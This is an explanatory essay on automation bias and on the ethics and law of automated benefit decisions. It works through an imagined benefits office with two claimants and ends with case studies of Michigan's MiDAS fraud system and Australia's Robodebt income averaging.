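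Finally, people may do less because they feel that they share responsibility with the machine. Psychologists call this general tendency social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone. The students in her own experiment made more errors if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. Still, this cause is the most relevant to an official who signs a decision that a program has prepared, because she can easily believe that the program made the decision, while its designers believe that she did.

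### When people ignore good advice

People also sometimes neglect automation that would have helped them. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" and called over-reliance "misuse". Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance operators placed on their skill, since their status depended on it and they wanted to know they could take over if necessary. She also cited research in which people let a computer assign tasks when they had little to do but overrode it when they were busy, which does not fit well with the theory that busy people defer to machines. In another study she described, computer assistance made results worse because operators still made every decision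 themselves and also had to check the computer.

The same tool can lead people to rely on it both too much and too little. Someone who has seen a computer put hundreds of pointless marks on X-rays may stop taking the marks seriously, yet still assume that an unmarked X-ray is clear. Advising such a reader to trust the computer less would help only with the unmarked X-rays, because the reader already trusts the marks too little.

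### Accountability, training and a second person

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, proposed making people accountable for their decisions as a "debiasing" measure. When Mosier and colleagues tried this with professional pilots, it had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little, or perhaps careful people tend to feel accountable.

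Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy again in a 2000 paper. *Check the box!*, a later study of automated hiring tools, reports that people in their flight simulations showed less automation bias if they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The benefit depends on what people are accountable for. An official whose manager counts closed cases is accountable for her speed, which gives her a reason to accept an automated score and move on. Reminding people of their responsibility does not seem to be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasising to users that the final decision was theirs did not help.

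In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors. Some students flew alone and others flew with a co-pilot, who shared responsibility for monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either, nor did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction.

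Students who were taught about automation bias and both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training. They still followed more than two in five, and the teaching didn't reduce omission errors at all. A warning gives people a reason to question an instruction in front of them, but it doesn't make them check a gauge when nothing prompts them to look. A benefits office that trains staff to question the program's flags could likewise expect fewer wrong refusals but as many wrong payments as before.

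### The accuracy of an official and a program together

These findings fit into a short formula for decisions with two possible answers, such as paying or refusing. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *r* the share of its right outputs that the human accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong outputs that the human corrects.

The pair can reach a right decision in two ways. Either the machine is right and the human accepts its output, which happens in *a·r* of all cases, or the machine is wrong and she corrects it, which happens in (1 − *a*)·*w*. Their accuracy together is therefore

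*a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*w*.

The two-answer condition matters because someone who rejects a wrong "refuse" recommendation can only choose the right answer, whereas an official who rejects a wrong sum of money might replace it with another wrong sum.

The machine alone has accuracy *a*. Adding the human helps only if her corrections outnumber the right outputs that she spoils, that is, if

(1 − *a*)·*w* > *a*·(1 − *r*).

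Suppose the benefits office's program is right 90 percent of the time (*a* = 0.9). The official accepts 95 percent of its right outputs (*r* = 0.95) and corrects 30 percent of its wrong ones (*w* = 0.3). Out of 1,000 claims, the program gets 900 right, and she accepts 855 of these and overturns 45. It gets 100 wrong, and she corrects 30. Together they decide 885 claims correctly, 15 fewer than the program would alone.

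Suppose that the official, working without the program, would have correctly decided 60 of the 100 claims that the program gets wrong and 790 of the 900 that it gets right, or 850 in total. With the program, she correctly decides only 30 of the first group but 855 of the second. She loses 30 correct decisions and gains 65, so the office makes 35 more correct decisions overall.

Perfect review of the files would still reach 970, as before.

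| Compared with | Correct decisions | The official and program together (885) |
|---|---|---|
| The official alone | 850 | 35 better |
| The program alone | 900 | 15 worse |
| Perfect review of every file | 970 | 85 worse |

Skitka's experiment has the same structure. The aid was right on 88 events and wrong on 12. Students who used it responded correctly, on average, to 83.03 of the 88 and 5.64 of the 12. These add up to 88.67, the total that Skitka reports, so the students did slightly better than the aid would have done alone. Compared with students who had no aid, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer of those where it was wrong.

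By the same formula, if the official became twice as likely to reject both right and wrong outputs, the office would get 870 claims right instead of 885. To improve on a program that is 90 percent accurate, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, and if the program is 99 percent accurate, more than 99 times as likely. With the more accurate program, she would also have fewer mistakes to learn from and, if Parasuraman and colleagues are right about steady machines, would be less attentive.

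In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They concluded that computerised advice improved clinicians' overall performance in most studies, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. Both can happen in the same office, as the example shows. The film readers' results show that advice can also worsen overall performance, at least when researchers select cases on which the software fails.

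Whether the program has made decisions worse in the example therefore depends on what they are compared with. If lawmakers require a human for the sake of accuracy, the decisions should be compared with those the program would make alone. By that measure the official makes decisions worse, although she is right in 30 of the 75 cases where she disagrees with the program.

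## The debate since 2001 on whether judging people from profiles wrongs them

Since 2001, when Daniel Solove made his comparison with Kafka's *The Trial*, lawyers and philosophers have argued about whether an office wrongs a claimant by deciding her case without listening to her. The experiments on over-reliance counted mistakes and did not address this question.

Those who think that judging people from profiles wrongs them explain the wrong in several ways. A claimant may lose influence over the decision. The office deciding her claim may treat her as an object, or judge her by what similar people did. Or she may be given no reasons by anyone who could ever be in her position. These explanations imply different remedies, and a single example shows most of the differences.

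### Two claimants with the same profile

Suppose the imaginary benefits office suspends payments to people its program identifies as probably not looking for work. Anna and Clara are both 34, live alone, pay the same rent and missed three appointments with their advisers in the past six months. The program has no other information about them. In past cases, 80 of every 100 claimants with this profile had no good reason for their absences and weren't looking for work, while the other 20 had good reasons and were looking for work. The program suspends both women's benefits.

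Anna missed her appointments because she didn't feel like going, and she has stopped looking for work. Clara kept applying for jobs. She missed her appointments because her violent former partner had found out when they were and was waiting outside the building. The office's rules excuse absences for a good reason, and any sensible official would accept hers. But the database has codes only for illness, job interviews and funerals, and the office doesn't take calls about suspensions.

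In the notation used earlier, the two women have the same profile *p*, so a program of the form *d* = *f*(*p*) must treat them alike, even though only Clara has something to say (*s*) that ought to change the result.

The office's mistake about Clara is bad in itself. The philosophical question is whether the office has wronged her in some further way, and whether it has wronged Anna at all.

### Losing influence

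The Commission's 1990 complaint about the data shadow rests on the premises that people have a strong interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that an office that applies a fixed procedure to recorded data leaves them no way to do so. If both are true, the office harms Anna as well as Clara.

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron made the complaint a legal argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). The American constitution's guarantee of due process generally entitles people to notice and a hearing when an agency takes away a benefit. Citron argued that automated systems weakened both, because agencies often couldn't explain a program's result and hearing officers tended to trust it. She also noted that people lose influence earlier, when programmers translate a policy into code. Programmers often change the policy as they do this, in effect making new rules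 without the public consultation that American agencies normally have to hold. On this account, Clara lost a say when someone chose the absence codes, and again when the program suspended her. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails of the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the program.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq is the best-known critic of the idea that such complaints justify a right to a human decision-maker. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he distinguishes taking part in a decision for its own sake from taking part to change the result, and he is sceptical about the value of the first. Criminal defendants in the United States may choose their lawyer, but the lawyer then acts for them, so Huq thinks the law protects the choice of an agent more than personal involvement. Legislatures also change people's rights without hearing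 from each of them. He suggests that wanting to deal with a human regardless of the result might be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share.

These examples describe what American law protects, and Huq accepts that this is only a rough guide to what people are owed. He admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer to the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan, who connects the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance to their participation as responsible equals. Huq doesn't find that view of the state compelling. A reader who finds it compelling will think the office wronged Anna too.

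It is easier to argue for taking part as a way to change the result. Huq recounts the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Clara likewise knows something that nobody else can tell the office. Anna doesn't, so on this version of the argument the office seems to have wronged only Clara.

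On an intermediate view, the office took a risk with Anna's interests by ignoring both women, and the risk happened not to harm her, much as a driver may run a red light and hit nobody. This explains why Anna might have a complaint without assuming that hearings are valuable regardless of what they achieve.

None of this requires a human to make the decision. A program that asked Clara for her reasons and acted on them would give her influence. People already influence every program by choosing its data and its target, so Huq argues that a right to a human decision is meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the program has classified someone.

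### Being treated as an object

Critics often add that using data to make decisions about people treats them as things. They usually appeal to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. German constitutional law has a related test, the object formula, under which the state violates human dignity if it turns a person into a mere object.

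The German Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea to data in 1969, in a case about a compulsory household survey. It warned that the state may not register and catalogue someone's whole personality as if she were a thing, but it upheld the survey, which had asked about holiday trips. A year later the Court conceded that people are often objects of the law in some sense, and looked for something more, such as treatment that shows contempt for a person's worth.

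The argument therefore needs a premise that deciding from a profile is treatment of this kind. The benefits office is a poor example of such treatment, because it suspends Clara only because it wrongly believes she doesn't qualify. It would be using people if it suspended them at random to frighten everyone else.

Kanellopoulou-Botti, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Human Intervention*, try to supply the missing premise. They trace the European right to a fear of people's "instrumentalization", and argue that programs ignore character and virtue because nobody can turn these into parameters. They also cite Kant on behalf of the official, who sets up the system and then can't change his mind when circumstances change. Their point about character may be fair in hiring, their main example, but it doesn't explain what happened to Clara. A benefits office shouldn't be judging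 her virtue, and her excuse is a fact about where a man was standing on three mornings, which an official could write down in one line.

"Dignity" is also too vague to settle the matter alone. Huq cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues regard dignity as the most central fundamental right, but point out that regulators have to choose an interpretation before they can assess a risk to it. On some interpretations, a program respects dignity better than a person does. Huq describes officials who rank people hastily, air their failings or take a dislike to them. Clara might well prefer ticking a box about her former partner to describing him to a stranger.

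Solove's comparison with Kafka gives a better account of Clara's complaint. He offered it as an alternative to George Orwell's Big Brother, the usual symbol of the dangers of databases. Big Brother watches people to control them, whereas the authorities in *The Trial* are mostly indifferent to the defendant, Joseph K. Nobody at the benefits office wishes Clara harm either, but the office suspended her income without bothering to ask why she had been absent.

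On this reading, the object argument is close to the argument about influence, but it adds a complaint about attitude. If the office had written to Clara asking for her reasons and the letter had been lost in the post, she would be just as poor and would have had just as little influence, but she could not accuse the office of indifference.

### Not understanding what happened

Kafka's defendant never learns what he is accused of, and some scholars regard this as a separate wrong. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, calls the interest at stake "cognitive sovereignty", meaning a person's ability and entitlement to understand her surroundings and her place in them reasonably accurately, especially where they affect her choices.

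Bygrave borrows the term "cognitive sovereignty" from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used it in 1986 for people's fading ability to judge for themselves what endangers them. Beck seems to have wanted people to rely on their own knowledge and experience. Bygrave thinks this is unrealistic, and asks instead whether people can get reliable knowledge from others and use it. He treats cognitive sovereignty as a matter of degree and thinks groups can have it too, such as a neighbourhood that wants to know why a program keeps flagging its residents. He distinguishes it from autonomy and dignity, and admits that he likes the term partly because campaigners need a weighty phrase to use against institutions that keep their methods secret.

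Suppose the office sends Clara a complete explanation: she missed three appointments, the database shows no excuse, and 80 percent of people with her profile have none. She now understands the decision but still has no money. The explanation is useful mainly because it tells her what to contest. Without it, she might have sent in proof of her rent instead of evidence that she had an excuse.

Bygrave believes that understanding is also valuable in itself, since people learn who they are partly by knowing their place in the world. That argument seems strained for a letter about missed appointments, though less so for a score that stays with someone for years. He notes that human decisions can be opaque too, citing some French decisions about childcare places, where parents can't see the favouritism involved.

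### Being judged by what similar people did

Another complaint is that the office judged people with Clara's profile and assumed she was like most of them, instead of judging Clara herself. If people have a right to be treated as individuals, this appears to violate it, but whether it does depends on what treating someone as an individual means.

Treating someone as an individual can't mean avoiding generalisations altogether, as the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out in *We Are All Different* (2011). An official who accepts a doctor's note relies on the generalisation that doctors' notes are usually true. He suggested that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available. By this standard, a program that considers 15 facts may do better than a clerk who considers two, but the benefits office still fails Clara because it could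 easily have phoned her for an explanation.

Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), ties the idea more closely to autonomy. In his view, decision-makers must give reasonable weight to relevant evidence of how someone has shaped her own life, and must not predict her choices in a way that belittles her ability to make them for herself. The office ignored Clara's job applications, which were good evidence of what she had chosen to do. Anna's complaint is weaker because the office guessed correctly about her, though it based the guess on other people's conduct. Huq notes a similar public worry that child-abuse risk scores may ignore a parent's efforts to turn her life around.

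Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice needs human judgment. He describes individual justice as deciding each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A predictive program can't do this because it works by generalising, and more data would only sort people into smaller groups. Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as consistency.

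The official who believes Clara also generalises, however. She has met frightened people and liars before, and Clara reminds her of the frightened ones. But unlike the program, whose designers had to list the relevant facts in advance, she can decide after hearing the case that an unlisted fact is relevant. This seems to be the sound part of Binns's claim, and it concerns when someone decides what is relevant more than whether anyone generalises.

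The complaint also applies to fewer decisions than one might expect. Bygrave observes that many government systems for calculating and paying benefits only apply fixed statutory rules, so they have little use for machine learning. If the office stopped using predictions and suspended everyone with three unexcused absences, it would judge Clara only by her own record, and she would still be just as badly off. Some people can fairly complain about being compared with similar people, but that isn't the main thing that went wrong in Clara's case.

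### Reasons from someone who could be in her place

It may matter who decides, as well as how. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, which they call role-reversibility. A juror can think "there but for the grace of god" about the defendant, and they regard judgment by such people as a form of self-rule. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants, since a program cannot be sent to prison or fall into poverty.

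*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) presents this argument as a reason for humans to keep making some judgments even if machines produced better results on every measure.

It is unclear how real the possibility of changing places has to be. A senior official with savings and a good pension could in theory end up claiming benefits, but she has little reason to worry about it. If a remote possibility is enough, role-reversibility does little to help Clara, but if the official must feel at risk of needing benefits herself, many human officials fail the test too.

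Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises the different objection that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving further ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. It could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. Anyone who disagrees needs to name an end that no machine could serve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez name mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

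Mercy would help Anna more than Clara, because Anna has no excuse and could only ask someone to let her off, whereas Clara wants the office to apply its own rule about good reasons. Huq doubts that Anna's hope for mercy could support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy, and he adds that it has become rare even in criminal justice. A defender of such a right could answer that Anna is entitled to a decision-maker who is able to show mercy, though not to the mercy itself. This answer is coherent, but it requires officials who may waive the rules as they see fit, and they will probably do so more often for people they like.

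A human signature doesn't guarantee that a human did the reasoning, either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for disputes over unemployment benefits. A program would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling, and a human referee would sign it if she agreed. The plan was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee could lose her own job one day, so she satisfies role-reversibility. But in five minutes she can hardly do more than check whether the program's reasons sound plausible.

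In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2025), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them consideration. This duty covers both what decision-makers come to believe about someone and how they act on that belief. Relying on an opaque program can breach it, and on their account a hurried referee would breach it too. The account fits Clara's case well, since the office owed her some effort to find out whether its belief about her was true before it took away her income. It owed Anna the same effort, even though its belief about her was correct.

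### Rules that people could accept

In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that respecting people's autonomy means subjecting them only to arrangements that they could reasonably endorse. One of their examples is a school district in Houston that rated teachers by their students' progress in tests and used the ratings in employment decisions. Whether teachers could reasonably endorse this depends on how reliable the ratings are, how much is at stake, whether the system holds teachers responsible for things they can't control, and whether some teachers bear more of the burden than others.

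The benefits office does badly on most of these points. Its program is wrong about one in five people with this profile, and those people lose their income. The office holds Clara responsible for absences that another person forced on her. The burden also falls mostly on people whose lives are difficult in ways the database doesn't record. Clara could therefore reasonably reject a rule that suspends benefits without asking people for their reasons. She could probably accept one that gave her two weeks to reply before the suspension took effect, whether a person or a program read the reply.

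The test is useful because it assesses a procedure before anyone knows who will benefit from it. Its weakness is the word "reasonably". A taxpayer might say that a claimant who misses three appointments should contact the office herself, and the test alone doesn't show that he is being unreasonable. His argument is poor in this case because the office wouldn't have taken her call.

### Whether another field would help

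Suppose the office responds to Clara's case by adding a code for threats and violence that claimants can enter online. Clara enters it, and the program lifts her suspension. The table shows how much of the wrong this removes on each account.

| What was wrong | Was Clara wronged? | Was Anna wronged? | Does the new field remove the wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had no influence over the result | Yes | Only if taking part matters for its own sake, or the risk alone wronged her | For Clara, yes, but not for people with other unlisted reasons |
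| The office was indifferent to her reasons | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the office has asked about one more reason |
| The office judged her by similar people | Yes | Perhaps | Partly, since it puts her in a smaller group |
| Nobody who could be in her place judged her | Yes | Yes | No |
| She could reasonably reject the procedure | Yes | Yes, since the same procedure applied to her | For Clara, mostly |

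If a critic thinks the field fully fixes the problem in Clara's case, their complaint is about a missing fact. A critic who still objects despite the field must think a human judge matters for some other reason, such as role-reversibility.

The field also has practical problems. Many people would hesitate to report a violent partner in a government database. The office can't verify a tick, so Anna could tick the box too. If it asks for a police report, it excludes everyone who was afraid to go to the police. The next claimant may have missed her appointments because her landlord changed the locks and she was guarding her belongings in the street. The office can add a code for that, but it will always be adding codes after someone has already needed them.

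A code also needs interpretation. In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, Noto La Diega (2018) argues that applying a rule always involves discretion, and that nobody can tell in advance which cases will be easy. His example is a 2016 British law on psychoactive substances. Parliament meant it to cover the recreational drugs called poppers and rejected amendments that would have exempted them, and some police forces enforced it accordingly. An official advisory council then explained that poppers affect the nervous system only indirectly, so the law did not cover them. A benefits office would face similar questions about its new code, such as whether a threat from a brother counts.

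Noto La Diega concluded that no algorithm at the time could interpret the law as a judge does. That is now a weaker reason to insist on humans, given programs like the one planned in Nevada. Discretion is still needed, whether a human or a program exercises it. Clara needs a procedure that can take account of a good reason nobody anticipated, which a longer list of codes can't do.

An open text box comes closer if the person reading it has the authority to act on what she writes, but otherwise it only lets her complain.

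### Whether people would be better off with the machine

Philosophers still disagree, but according to *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the United States, China, the European Union and the African Union are among the governments and regional bodies that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, in which humans have the final say. Huq's main objection is that rights to such review could leave the people they are meant to protect worse off.

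The objection is that human decision-makers also judge by category and are often biased and inconsistent. Even Kanellopoulou-Botti and colleagues, who want human intervention, concede that favouritism has done a lot of damage in recruitment for public jobs. A program at least applies the same standard to everyone, which is one way of respecting people as equals.

Huq's main example is the American federal sentencing guidelines, which worked as a very simple algorithm for setting prison terms. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that they no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq doubts that judges were responding to relevant facts that the guidelines left out, though it is possible. Facts about offenders would not easily explain why sentences came to depend more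 on the judge. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, where the city gave in to public pressure and stopped using an effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer.

His point applies to Clara's case if the office holds hearings. If 20 of 100 claimants with her profile have good reasons, the program suspends all 100 and is right 80 times. Suppose an official hears each claimant instead. She recognises 18 of the 20 good reasons, but 25 of the other 80 claimants deceive her. She makes 73 correct decisions, seven fewer than the program. Anyone who considers only Clara will overlook the 25 claimants who avoided suspension by deceiving the official.

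But the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. The hearings reduce wrong suspensions from 20 to 2 and increase wrong payments from 0 to 25. Leaving aside the official's salary, they are worth having if one wrong suspension is more than about 1.4 times as bad as one wrong payment (25 divided by 18). Since Clara could lose her home, that seems a modest assumption. Huq finds it hard to see why anyone would want more errors, unevenly distributed, unless the machine was biased to begin with. The reason here is that losing a month's income harms a poor person more than paying it in error harms the state. If the official were more gullible, or worse at recognising good reasons, the program without hearings could be the better choice.

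Consistency is also less valuable than it first appears. The program treated Anna and Clara alike because it couldn't distinguish them, and treating different cases alike respects neither person. Orwat and colleagues add that a program applies one set of rules to everybody it covers, so even a small error can affect many people. Officials' errors are more scattered, but that makes them harder to find and correct, whereas a missing absence code is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

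Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to the broader claim that human judgment is too flawed to be worth keeping. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that comparisons between humans and machines tend to leave out. Accuracy figures can indeed miss these considerations, but that doesn't show that hurried officials give them much weight. The sentencing evidence also suggests that some judges' discretion did more harm than good.

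Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his proposal as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that the public may one day call for machines to decide. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80 percent of the people it rates at 80 percent turn out as predicted. Huq may intend more. In this statistical sense, the program that suspended Clara is already perfectly calibrated for people with her profile, yet she still has good reason to complain.

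Huq can answer that law should aim at the best overall mix of decisions and give agencies a reason to build better programs. If officials quietly corrected each case like Clara's by hand, perhaps nobody would ever improve the database. But the office also needs a way to learn that its list of excuses is too short, and the people the program has wrongly suspended are best placed to tell it. The office can hear from them without letting an official overrule the program at will. For example, it could read the claimant's reply before each suspension and let the official decide only whether the reply gave a good reason.

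## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, 2013–2023

The benefits office would have avoided its mistake if it had asked Clara for her reasons before suspending her payments. Michigan and Australia both had programmes that asked people for their side first, but both later withdrew huge numbers of accusations or debts. In the Netherlands, a statistical model helped choose which parents to check for childcare-benefit errors, and harsh rules then ruined many families. Official inquiries and courts examined all three programmes, so it is possible to see how much of the damage came from automation.

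### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to detect unemployment benefit fraud. MiDAS often made the finding of fraud automatically, until the agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015. Five former claimants sued over them, and the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the system worked.

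MiDAS used people's benefit applications, the reports they filed every two weeks, and their employers' reports of wages and reasons for leaving. The software flagged anyone who received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. That is weak evidence of fraud, since someone who loses a job in May may honestly receive both. The agency asked employers to list wages week by week. When an employer didn't, the software divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks. One claimant received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

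The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", or that someone else had filed her claim or reported for her, the software found intentional fraud even if she had denied it in the first question. It also found intentional fraud if she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

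Many people probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it contacted people who had stopped claiming long before. The emails told them to check their online accounts but didn't mention fraud, and the agency kept posting letters to the same addresses after earlier ones had been returned. But the court also noted that someone had regularly logged in to several of the plaintiffs' accounts.

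Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional falsehood or omission. The court found that MiDAS had no means of determining intent, so in practice the outcome depended on whether a claimant returned a form and which boxes she ticked. If she denied the accusation by ticking "no" to the first question but ticked "I needed the money" for the second, her denial had no effect.

For overpayments of $500 or more, the legislature had set the fraud penalty at four times the overpayment, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 in benefit repayments and a further $28,380 as a penalty. A finding of fraud by a careful official would have carried the same penalty.

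### What Michigan's staff did

Staff could carry out every stage except sending the questionnaire, including opening a case, entering a reply and issuing the finding. But they used the same decision trees as the software, so an official could also find someone guilty because they had not returned a form.

In Michelle Davison's case, the agency sent the questionnaire to an address in Flint where she had probably stopped living. She phoned in December 2014 and gave a homeless shelter as her new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and 17 days later it issued a fraud finding. A claims examiner later swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved it. So both had accepted the result without hearing from Davison. She won a late appeal in 2017.

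In another plaintiff's case, an employee typed in replies the man had given two years earlier and opened a fraud investigation. According to the log, the software closed his cases about four hours later. An employee nevertheless swore that she had decided them, so even the agency's staff could not reliably tell whether a person or the software had made a decision.

Automation bias may explain some of this, but the agency also intended its staff to have less discretion. CSG, a contractor on the project, had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. An official who recorded a fraud finding despite privately doubting that silence proved fraud was following the agency's policy rather than trusting the machine too much.

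### How often Michigan was wrong

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The software resolved the case | 40,195 | 85% |
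| The software started the case and an investigator took it over | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,000, or 70 percent of the cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier state review had found errors in 93 percent of automatically decided cases. The cases in the table, plus 4,955 that had gone through appeals, concerned 49,910 people. The federal court put the number of people at 67,740, but it was probably counting cases, since the agency's cases add up to 67,739.

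The lower reversal rate for cases that investigators handled doesn't prove that they corrected the software's mistakes, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and investigators may have received the ones with better evidence. Even so, the error rate was still very high when a person was involved.

A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended fraud. The agency had wrongly accused them of fraud, which carried a penalty several times larger than the debt.

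The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals in cases with some staff involvement, about halfway through the review of those cases. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. In another 15 percent, reviewers reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5 percent they considered information that had arrived after the original decision. More than a fifth of these reversals therefore depended on facts the agency could have had if it had waited or tried harder to reach someone. In those cases, the loss of influence probably caused the bad decision.

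Some claimants may have lost only their influence over the decision. Two of the five plaintiffs were bankrupt when they later signed court settlements admitting fraud. If the admissions were true, the agency had reached the right result without giving these plaintiffs a proper chance to answer. But people also sign such settlements to end a dispute, so the admissions may not be reliable.

Redress came slowly and left many people out. In 2019, the State of Michigan reported refunds of more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people (*State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*). A separate class action led to a $20 million settlement, announced seven years after the case began (State of Michigan, 2022). The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, because Michigan's Supreme Court had ruled that earlier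 claims came too late. A court approved it in January 2024 for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

In the federal lawsuit, the trial judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS denied people basic due process. But he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because some people had received no notice, others had received a confusing one, and staff involvement varied. The Sixth Circuit then ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023) that two agency supervisors were not liable to the four remaining plaintiffs, who had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

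### Australia's Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's federal government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to recover social security payments it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains the calculation. The law set benefits according to a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients reported as they went along. The tax office held income totals for longer periods. Robodebt divided those totals equally among fortnights and compared the results with the reported income.

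A simplified example shows how income averaging creates a false debt. A woman earns 13,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of work, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The system divides 13,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by half of any income above 100 dollars, the system calculates that she was overpaid (500 − 100) ÷ 2 = 200 dollars each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that makes a debt of 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

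Averaging gives the correct debt when income is steady. Someone who earned 500 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, and reported nothing during the 13 when he also claimed benefit, would owe 2,600 dollars. The system could also miss real overpayments. If a third person earned 900 dollars all year, in a single fortnight on benefit, and hid it, her average would be about 35 dollars a fortnight, which is below the threshold.

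| | Annual earnings | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked half the year, then claimed honestly | $13,000 | $0 | $2,600 |
| Earned $500 every fortnight and hid it while claiming | $13,000 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Earned $900 in one fortnight on benefit and hid it | $900 | $400 | $0 |

The first two people have the same annual earnings, so that total alone cannot distinguish them, but dates of employment could help. The Federal Court of Australia describes the system as spreading income over the relevant period of employment. If the woman's record correctly showed that her job ended halfway through the year, this would assign her 1,000 dollars in each fortnight of work and nothing afterwards. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes spreading income over all the fortnights of the year, as in the example. Either way, the method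 fails for casual workers whose hours change within a job, and many people on benefits do casual work.

### How people could answer a Robodebt letter

When averaging suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update her income. If she didn't reply, or sent too little evidence, it used the averages and demanded repayment. The woman in the example could have changed the result by sending her old payslips, so machine determinism doesn't quite describe this process. But the programme went back to the tax year 2010–11, and many people found it very hard to get documents from employers they had left years before.

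In Robodebt, the shift in the burden of proof mattered more than the software. A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the government held people liable unless they could disprove its estimate of their income.

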